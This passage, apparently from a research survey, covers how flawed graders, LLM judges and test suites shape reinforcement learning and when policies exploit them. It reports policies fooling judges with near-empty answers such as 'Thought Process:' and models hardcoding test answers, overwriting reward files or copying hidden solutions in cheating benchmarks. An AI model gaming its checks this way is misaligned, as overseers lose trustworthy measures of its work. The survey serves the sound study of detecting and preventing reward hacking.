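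The false reward was there from the start and didn't grow. In the Qwen runs, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. For DeepSeek, the share fell slightly.

The models made the same mistakes before training. Zhang picked 11 exercises where a particular wrong output kept earning reward, then sampled new programs from the models as they were before training. On 9 of the 11 exercises, programs that passed the original tests produced the wrong output at least as often before training as after.

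The models also did not converge on a single way to exploit the tests. On the exercise with the most persistent false reward, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. The programs looked like honest attempts with bugs.

Since 400 steps might be too few for exploitation to develop, Zhang ran DeepSeek and Llama for 800 steps with three new seeds each. The share of false reward still didn't grow. This is good evidence of no growth for DeepSeek, where the analysis would probably have detected an increase of 0.43 points per 100 steps, but for Llama it would more likely than not have missed an increase of four points over the whole run.

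GRPO's credit assignment helps explain the lack of growth. When a correct program and an accepted error appear in the same group, they get the same advantage, so the update does not favor the error over the correct program. But in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage went to errors. If accepted errors reinforce themselves, we would expect some growth on these exercises.

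Perhaps the training was too mild for that. A model that improves by two points hasn't changed much, so the errors in its rewarded programs should look much like those it made before training. Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises. Larger models might find more ways to pass, and longer tasks offer more of them.

### Why random errors average out and persistent ones don't

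Studies of random grading errors also found that models can learn well from an imperfect grader. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates how training ends for different values of $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the grader's two error rates. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, however slowly. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

Slower learning still matters when compute is limited. In one experiment from that study, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, a model trained with a noisy grader ($J = 0.3$) scored 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. A model trained without noise scored 20.8.

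Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and reversed all the test results for a group of programs with probability $p$. A full reversal changes each reward from $r$ to $1-r$, which flips the sign of every advantage $A$. The average advantage is then

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

With $p = 0.2$, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. The trained model's average test score stayed within 1 point of the noise-free result (89.0%) for noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These estimates are fairly rough. At 20% noise, the 95% interval includes a loss of 2.9 points.

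Errors in individual results did more damage than errors in whole groups. Reversing the results of 10% of individual programs or tests lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points, although most of these settings had only one or two runs. Individual errors scramble the comparison between programs in a group, while reversing the whole group either preserves that comparison or inverts it.

In all of these experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a task, whereas a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Suppose a correct grader would give a wrong program an advantage of −1. If the grader's verdict is randomly reversed 20% of the time, the program gets −1 four times out of five and +1 otherwise, for an average of −0.6, so more training makes the program rarer. But the three sorting tests always accept the lookup program, so it gets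 a positive advantage whenever another program in its group fails, and more training reinforces it further.

In the random-noise experiments, the noise-free grader and the final evaluation both ran the three original MBPP tests, the same kind of tests that Zhang found to be leaky. A model that had learned to write wrong programs that pass those tests would have received full marks from both, which is another reason not to read the results as evidence that weak tests are harmless.

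Plesner and colleagues also tested a more realistic source of errors, a judge model that predicts whether a program would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 87.1%, not far below the noise-free peak of 90.0%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. There was only one run with each judge, but persistent errors would be expected to produce this pattern.

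### Persistent errors on purpose

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built persistent errors into a grader to see how they affect training. The models were trained to add and subtract decimal numbers, and with a correct grader their accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. A grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python" wiped out a model's accuracy.

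A grader with the same flaw for the word "Certainly" did much less harm. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly worked through the arithmetic properly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain a trigger $t$, such as the word "python", and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that a correct grader would give to answer $y$. Then

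$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

For example, suppose four answers in a group of eight are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If four answers contain the trigger and three of those are correct, the conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, which means the trigger tends to appear in correct answers.

The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. The plateau occurred because once every answer contains the trigger, every answer passes, so there are no reward differences for GRPO to use. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared during training, since correct answers earned reward without them. The initial error rate alone therefore predicted the outcome poorly.

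In one comparison, a grader accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the true one, whether too high or too low. The researchers then changed it to accept them on one side only. The new grader accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, so its static score would be at least as good on any fixed pool of answers, but it trained worse models, particularly for OLMo3-7B. The researchers attribute this to one-sided errors pushing the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate, whereas two-sided errors leave it centred on the truth.

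False rejections were less dangerous in this setting. Even when the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, the models found workarounds and kept learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo evaded the language detector by adding repetitive English words.

Occasional access to a correct grader also helped. Using one on every tenth step mostly rescued the models that would otherwise have plateaued, but the "python" model still collapsed unless the correct grader ran on every second step.

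### Flaws that work on every task

Persistent errors ruined models in the arithmetic experiments but hardly affected Zhang's. The experiments differed in both the amount of learning and the kind of flaw. The word "python" earned reward on every problem, so what a model learned from one success also earned reward on the next problem. A leaky MBPP exercise accepts only particular bugs in a particular function. Writing those bugs more often earns no reward on other exercises and should do little harm to the model's performance on them.

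*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a natural example of a flaw that a model can exploit across tasks. The model sees descriptions of several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The grader checks whether the rule gives every train the right label. A model can pass without finding any rule by listing the answers ("train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound", and so on).

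A static score could easily miss this flaw. In a pool of wrong rules from honest attempts, every rule would mislabel at least one train, so the grader would reject them all and get a perfect score.

Helff and colleagues fix the check by renaming the trains and cars before testing the rule, so that a rule about red cars still works but a list of train names fails. They trained two copies of the same model, one with the original check and one with the renaming check. With the original check, a gap opened between the reward and the score under renaming. Gupta and Joshi report that it began at about step 250 and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

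Released models take the same shortcut, and do so more often when the honest solution is hard to find. Together, the models in the study gave 40 such answers on the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 on its ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini gave none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which Helff and colleagues class as models without this kind of reinforcement learning, gave none, although the model families also differ in other ways.

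### When static quality has mattered

Very large differences in static accuracy seem to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The effects of smaller differences are less predictable. In another study they cite, an answer checker that was far more accurate than a standard one on fixed answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

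RobustTests provides the best evidence that static quality matters in test suites. Its tests reject a wider variety of nearly correct programs and led to a better model. The HardTests comparison also favors static quality, but it is too small to be conclusive, and the result did not hold up in the larger experiment. Zhang's results suggest that when the remaining leaks are bugs specific to individual exercises and training is light, fixing them mostly makes the reward more accurate and adds little to the model's ability.

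A higher static score is least informative about grader flaws that can be exploited on many tasks. Fixing one such flaw may not change the score, but it can matter more than catching hundreds of ordinary bugs, as the renaming check shows.

This is a particular concern for coding agents. A policy that learns on one task to overwrite the reward file with a background process can do the same on any other task that uses the same scripts. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for agents, so the evidence on these graders still comes from audits and from incidents such as the Gaia2 policy learning to overwhelm its judge model.

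## Can an audit before training predict which flaws of an AI judge get exploited?

In one set of small experiments, an audit before training correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first in nearly every run where it exploited one. The audit worked because it covered the policy as well as the judge. Testing the judge alone showed which wrong answers it would accept, but not which of those answers the policy would learn to give.

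The best evidence comes from AI judges. Researchers score judges much as they score test suites, by accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but they have also followed specific judge flaws through training. Most of these judges receive a policy's answer to a maths or science question, along with the correct answer, and decide whether the two match. Rule-based checkers can do this too, but they are less flexible than judge models. Nearly everything they accept is correct, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) that they recognise only 86% of correct answers on average, because many correct answers come in an unexpected format.

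### Judges that accept a colon

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, stopped answering questions and produced only empty opening phrases. When the researchers tested it afterwards, 94.26% of its answers consisted only of "Thought Process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked about 90% of the answers correct, even though its prompt always included the right answer.

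The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers, including a colon, a blank space and the word "Solution", on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. The table compares the results with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of fixed answers with human-checked labels.

| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
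| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

A judge's accuracy on the benchmark is a poor predictor of whether it accepts near-empty answers, such as a lone colon. Qwen2.5-72B is more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B but accepts them five times as often. The benchmark presumably contains few such answers, so a judge could accept all of them and still score well.

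Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut the 72B judge's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on a set of school maths problems, though only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions.

Training on examples of the flaw also helped. The researchers cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentence, labelled them all as incorrect, and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7B judge accepted 0.1% of the near-empty answers and scored 94.5% on VerifyBench. None of the ten test strings was in the added data, so the judge had learned more than a list of strings to reject. But the test used fixed answers, and a policy in training could find others that the judge wrongly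 accepts.

### A more accurate judge that did worse in training

Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, as a judge before and after fine-tuning it to grade answers. Fine-tuning raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on difficult answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. The researchers then trained a policy with each version, using the judge to recheck any answer the rules rejected.

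With the original judge, the policy reached an average of 57.3% on six maths benchmarks. With the fine-tuned judge, it peaked at 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from rules alone. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned judge's rewards rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's ratings of the same policy. Those ratings later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish.

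Attacking the two judges before training would not have clearly shown which one the policy would exploit. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time and gibberish 10.6% of the time. The original judge accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time, yet the policy never exploited it. The researchers suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit it. The policy may have produced such answers too rarely for the judge to reward them.

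The attacks were more useful for finding a safe judge. xVerify-3B gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and it accepted each of six main kinds of fake answer at most 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, xVerify-3B's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. General-Verifier had the same precision as xVerify-3B and higher recall on the difficult fixed answers, but it accepted one kind of fake answer 28.5% of the time.

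### Counting how often a flaw will earn reward

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether the policy's own habits explain which flaws it exploits. A wrong answer can only earn reward if the policy gives it and the judge accepts it. Write $p$ for the answer's propensity, $f$ for its false-positive rate and $N$ for the number of responses in each training step. The answer then earns an average of

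$$N \cdot p \cdot f$$

rewards per step. The product $p \cdot f$ is its exposure, and multiplying by $N$ turns it into a count.

For example, one of their policies gave a bare claim that "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct in 2.13% of its responses, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, that makes 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewards per step. The same policy gave a claim of correctness followed by an empty explanation in only 0.59% of its responses, and the judge accepted it on 90% of problems, for about 1.35 rewards per step. The policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim first, which matches the ranking by exposure rather than the ranking by false-positive rate.

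The policy hardly ever gave fake answers on its own. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 of its responses for 14 kinds of fake answer and found 19 examples. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step for them.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some of them with fake answers. They prepared three such policies, and each kind of fake answer made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. A judge's false-positive rate for a given fake answer stays the same across the three policies while their propensity to produce it changes, which lets the researchers separate the effects of the two.

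Next came the audit. It measured false-positive rates on 471 problems and propensities on 4,000 samples from each policy for each set of training problems. Finally, the researchers trained the policies for 300 steps of GRPO with the judge as the only source of reward. There were 36 main runs with seven judges:

- 24 core runs, with four judges, on both hard and easy problems;
- nine runs with three other judges, on hard problems;
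- three control runs without planted answers.

The policy exploited at least one kind of fake answer in 12 of these runs. The table shows how often each measure gave its top rank to the kind the policy exploited first.

| Measure | Correct, out of 12 runs | AUROC, core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Static accuracy of the judge | – | 0.379 |

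AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random exploited case above a random unexploited one, where a case is one kind of fake answer in one run. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Static accuracy is one number per judge and problem set, so it is the same for every fake answer in a run. It can be used to rank judges and problem sets, but it can't be used to predict which flaw a policy will find. Lyu and colleagues treated low accuracy as the warning sign, so a value below 0.5 means exploitation was somewhat more common with the more accurate judges. With only four judges, that could easily be chance.

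The false-positive rate alone has a high AUROC because judges reject most kinds of fake answer, and those kinds don't get exploited. It is much worse at predicting which of the several kinds a weak judge accepts will be exploited. In five of the 12 runs, the kind exploited first had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Exposure also helps explain the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against each of the two judges from that experiment. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on only 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run with the original judge in which its highest exposure exceeded the level at which exploitation occurred elsewhere.

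### Predictions recorded in advance

A rule that fits 12 runs could still fail on new ones, so Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. Six of these runs used policies with only two planted kinds, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose the pairs so that predictions based on exposure would conflict with those based on either the false-positive rate or propensity, and the exposure predictions were correct in all six runs.

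In the other four runs, a rule rejected one kind of fake answer, as a patch would. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two runs, the rule blocked the kind with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same kind as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the kind that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited another kind instead, and its first exploit came only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 in the other.

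Exposure also gave a rough idea of timing. With $x$ for the expected rewards per step at the start, the first exploit in the main runs took hold at about step

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}},$$

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time. For the boast, with $x = 3.33$, the formula gives step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. The actual step was 60. In all six runs with two planted kinds, exploitation began earlier than the central prediction but within the range.

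### Why exploitation happened only on hard problems

The starting policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times. In seven of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some fake answers on easy problems didn't spread even though they had an expected 9.4 rewards per step.

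GRPO's comparison within groups explains this. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of all the answers in a group and a share $f$ of the fake ones. A fake answer's average advantage is then roughly

$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

The boast, for example, is a fake answer that passes 61% of the time ($f = 0.61$). On hard problems, where the judges accepted around 21% of all answers, its average advantage is about +0.98. On easy problems, where they accepted around 64%, it is about −0.06. The boast is therefore a big improvement for a policy that usually fails, but slightly worse than average for one that usually succeeds. Multiplying this advantage by propensity raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. The mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation, though the gap in advantage was similar within a single source.

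### Why the first exploit may not be the last

The audit describes the policy at the start of training, and it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted kinds of flaw, the policy exploited one kind first and switched to the other 10, 20 and 130 steps later. At the start of training, the kinds exploited second had only 0.9 to 1.5 expected rewards per step.

The formula for the average advantage also explains why one exploit replaces another. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, $q$ rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a kind of answer that the judge accepts more often can then spread. Every later exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the one it replaced. The policy must also still be producing the later exploit for it to take over. In one run, the judge accepted the empty explanation on 90% of problems, but the policy had already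 stopped producing it, so the boast remained the main exploit.

An auditor who wants to predict where a long training run will end up therefore needs the false-positive rates as well as the exposures, and should probably measure propensity again during training.

### How far the exposure result reaches

These results all come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, working on maths problems with whole-number answers. The researchers had to plant the flaws, and none of the three control runs showed any exploitation. The experiments are good evidence that exposure determines which of several available exploits comes first, but they provide little evidence about how a policy comes to produce a fake answer.

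Larger policies can evidently find exploits without any planting, as the 7B policies did in Zhao and colleagues' and Huang and colleagues' experiments. Chance also affects the outcome. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which five of ten runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In such a case, an audit could give a probability but not a certain prediction.

An audit can also miss rare kinds of fake answer. A kind that never appears in 4,000 samples could still earn up to about 0.19 rewards per step, which is too little to matter in 300 steps. If the timing formula held for longer runs, such an answer could take hold after roughly 1,560 steps. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that longer runs need larger audits. A bigger limitation is that the audit covers only the kinds of fake answer on its list, and a stronger policy may find others.

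### Judges that grade against a rubric

Open-ended answers, such as medical advice, have no single correct version, so a judge can check them against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7B policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked both judges' decisions. On fixed medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%. On science answers, the figures were 75.8% and 92.1%.

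Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

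Static agreement predicted the better judge here, which fits the earlier pattern that large differences in accuracy matter. It didn't predict that the weak judge's errors would keep growing. Each setting had only one training run, and panel members can share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges make such similar errors that together they are worth about two independent votes.

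A stronger judge can't fix a poor rubric. After a policy was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, panel members who used the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of prompts. The same models preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. No measure of how well a judge applies the rubric would detect this problem.

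### How well reward-model benchmarks predict training results

Reward model benchmarks have been compared with training results the longest, and the early findings were discouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy had a weak positive relationship with the trained policy's performance, and that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies that performed quite differently.

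*RewardBench 2* predicted the results of best-of-$n$ sampling much better. Across 113 reward models that each chose the best of 16 answers, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Here the score was mainly useful for ruling out bad reward models, since suitable ones with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

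Top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when they started from a different model than the policy did, even if both models were fine-tuned from the same base. Training the reward models on different kinds of prompts than the policy also hurt results. As with exposure, the result depended on the combination of grader and policy, which a score for the grader alone can't capture.

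More recent work tries to build better scores. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that ordinary accuracy treats every wrong ranking of two answers as equally harmful, although some do no damage in training. Versions that account for harm usually predict training results better, but the relationship can still be weak. *R-Align* (2026) studies judges that explain their verdicts. Verdict accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while a score that also accounts for whether the explanation is sound reached a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict results from best-of-$n$ and PPO better than other benchmarks' scores do. Each of these papers proposed the measure that performed best in its own comparison, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

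### What carries over to test suites

The basic arithmetic of exposure applies to any grader, but it is simpler for a reliable test suite because a given program either always passes or always fails. A task's exposure is then the share of the policy's programs that are wrong but pass. An author can estimate it by sampling programs from the policy, running the tests and checking the passing programs more carefully. Zhang's leakiness audit is similar but divides by the number of passing programs instead of the total.

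*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* a grader before training, which means running it on many generated answers to find wrong ones that it accepts. Lyu and colleagues point out that fuzzing doesn't measure how often the policy would produce those answers, and that frequency is also needed to predict exploitation.

The lesson about difficulty should also carry over, because GRPO uses only the rewards, whatever grader produced them. If the policy almost never solves a task, a wrong solution that the grader accepts gets a large advantage, so a test author with limited time should check the tests for the hardest tasks first.

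The short list of fake answers doesn't work for ordinary gaps in tests, because each gap usually affects only one task, whereas a judge that accepts "{" does so on many problems. Adding up the exposures of a thousand gaps would give a large number, but it wouldn't predict that any one of them will come to dominate training.

Tampering with the grader's surroundings is more like the judge flaws, because the same trick can work on many tasks. Current agents also attempt such tampering far more often than Lyu and colleagues' policy gave fake answers. At 0.8%, the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, 256 responses would contain about two attempts. If all of them used the same trick and it always worked, the exposure would be about 2.0 rewards per step, slightly above 1.9, the lowest level at which any exploit took hold in the main runs. This comparison is rough, because real attempts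 would vary more and often fail, and the two settings are very different, but it suggests that nobody would need to plant these exploits.

Studies of coding tasks provide some direct evidence. Lyu and colleagues cite one that used tasks with deliberate loopholes, where the model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affected when hacking began. Gupta and Joshi summarize another in which the policy could overwrite the code that ran its tests. Hacking became established in only a minority of cases, but at its peak it accounted for 80% to 90% of the policy's responses.

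## Does any benchmark measure a grader's exploit resistance?

No published benchmark appears to rank models by how well the graders they write resist exploits. Several benchmarks measure related things, such as how often models cheat, whether existing graders have flaws, or whether monitors detect cheating. A few studies come much closer by attacking graders directly, but they compare ways of repairing graders rather than the models that write them.

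### Five requirements

A score for exploit resistance should meet five requirements.

1. **The score describes the grader.** A benchmark that keeps one grader and compares models on it measures the models.
2. **The attacker adapts to the grader.** A fixed pool of wrong solutions can't.
3. **Legitimate solutions still have to pass.** Nobody can exploit a grader that rejects everything, but nobody can train a model with it either.
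4. **The attackers are held out, and some are stronger than the grader's author.** If the author could practise against the attackers, a good score may only mean that the grader blocks their particular tricks.
5. **Somebody has checked the score against real training.** Froger and colleagues learned that a policy could overwhelm the judge model in their Gaia2 grader by training one.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 graders for robots. It points out that average accuracy may be enough for a grader that only selects among existing attempts, but that accepting one rare kind of error can make a grader unusable in training.

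The table compares the main kinds of benchmark, tool and study with these requirements.

| | Scores the grader | Attacker adapts | Legitimate work must pass | Attackers held out | Checked against training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-writing benchmarks | Test suite only | No | Usually | No | No |
| Reward-model benchmarks | Yes | No | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Benchmarks of how often models cheat | No | Within a run | Usually | Yes | No |
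| Audits that only read the grader | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Audits that attack the grader | Yes | Yes | Not in the main score | No | No |
| Benchmarks for monitors | Monitor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reward writing for simulated robots | Yes | Yes | In effect | No | Yes |
| Studies of attack and repair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Benchmarks of how often models cheat

Most benchmarks of reward hacking hold the grader fixed and score the policy. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easy to recognise by making the tasks impossible. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, a test for the sorting task might require [3, 1, 2] to come back as [1, 3, 2]. The other version keeps the correct test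 and adds a contradictory copy. The prompt tells the agent to stop and report tests that conflict with the instructions, so any pass counts as cheating.

On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of those whose tests contained one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On contest problems whose tests contained one wrong answer, it cheated on only 2.9%. The strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate on contest problems with contradictory tests from 92% to 1%. Letting the agent resubmit after a failure had a smaller effect, raising the average cheating rate across all models from 33% to 38% on project tasks with contradictory tests.

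*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests coding agents on 154 hard contest problems, nearly all of which have honest solutions. The agent works in a folder that contains the testing script and most of the test cases, and it can read or edit both. On the 145 problems with sound tests, three commercial agents hardcoded answers to test cases in 0% to 2.1% of attempts. The other nine problems have tests that reject some valid answers or break the problem's own rules, and the agents hardcoded answers on two to four of them. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that graders that reject correct work can also provoke cheating.

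Longer tasks offer more shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching server logs for particular errors. One task takes about eight tool calls to solve honestly, but OpenAI's o3 finished in two by copying precomputed answers from a file that the instructions never mentioned. Automatic rules search a log of the agent's actions for such shortcuts, while a separate grader checks the result, so a run can be correct and still count as cheating.

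On Thaman's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated, DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%. The two DeepSeek models share a base model, but R1-Zero was then trained only with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly to imitate examples. The comparison is good evidence that the later training caused the difference in cheating, though the two models' training differed in more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

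Another approach is to plant shortcuts and record which models take them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added shortcuts to 21 text games: hidden solutions, bugs in the game code, and files containing the opponent's prompt. Average cheating rates for 12 models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one kind of shortcut is a poor predictor of its rate for the others. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, but it exploited the bugs in 28% of its trajectories.

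*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does the same for 89 terminal tasks by leaving the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent can open. With no warning, the share of runs in which models opened these files ranged from 22.7% for Kimi K3 to 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A general instruction to avoid exploiting vulnerabilities lowered the rate for four of the five models but raised it to 59.8% for Gemini. These rates are minimums because the software that records cheating detects only the planted shortcuts.

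The same researchers also ran four of their models on two of the older benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2% of the EvilGenie ones. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated the most on the terminal tasks and the least on ImpossibleBench. A cheating rate therefore depends on both the model and the setting, and it can't be converted into a score for the model or the grader alone.

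These benchmarks provide some evidence about graders when the models stay the same and the environment changes. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from the agent cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, though not from writing code that recognises a particular test. When Thaman hardened the environments, for instance by removing the file of precomputed answers, cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%. This implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents solved as many tasks as before.

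Experiments like these could compare graders written by different authors. But the models were only trying to finish their tasks, so a low exploit rate may reflect a weaker search for exploits than training would produce.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what happens to a test suite when an agent optimizes against it. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent builds a large program, ranging from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent can run a visible test suite, which checks features one at a time, as often as its budget allows. A hidden suite checks the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

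If a program passes a share $s_{\text{val}}$ of the visible tests and a share $s_{\text{test}}$ of the hidden ones, its reward hacking gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}.$$

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden test pass rates varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. On the longest tasks the gap reached 100 points, which means a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of stored answers instead of a working compiler.

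Reward hacking probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because an honest programmer can easily build features that work separately but fail together. The distinction matters less when choosing a grader, since both the honest failure and the table of answers would pass the visible tests.

More search didn't reliably close the gap. In several settings, the worst gaps widened as agents kept refining their code against the visible tests. The models' weights were fixed, so the optimization pressure came only from search.

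SpecBench has only one visible test suite per task, so it can rank agents but not suites. A modest change would turn it into a benchmark for test writers. Each model would write its own visible suite for every task, and the same agents would then optimize against each suite. With the hidden suite held constant, the gap between visible and hidden scores would show how much incorrect work each visible suite accepts.

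### Tools that audit existing graders

Auditing tools examine graders, mostly ones that people wrote. The cheapest tools only read them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which has a language model look for contradictions among a task's instructions, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings. BenchGuard found 12 defects in a benchmark of scientific programming, all confirmed by the benchmark's authors. In one task, the instructions require drugs to be written in a standard chemical notation, but the script searches for their ordinary names. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the issues that experts had identified, for under $15.

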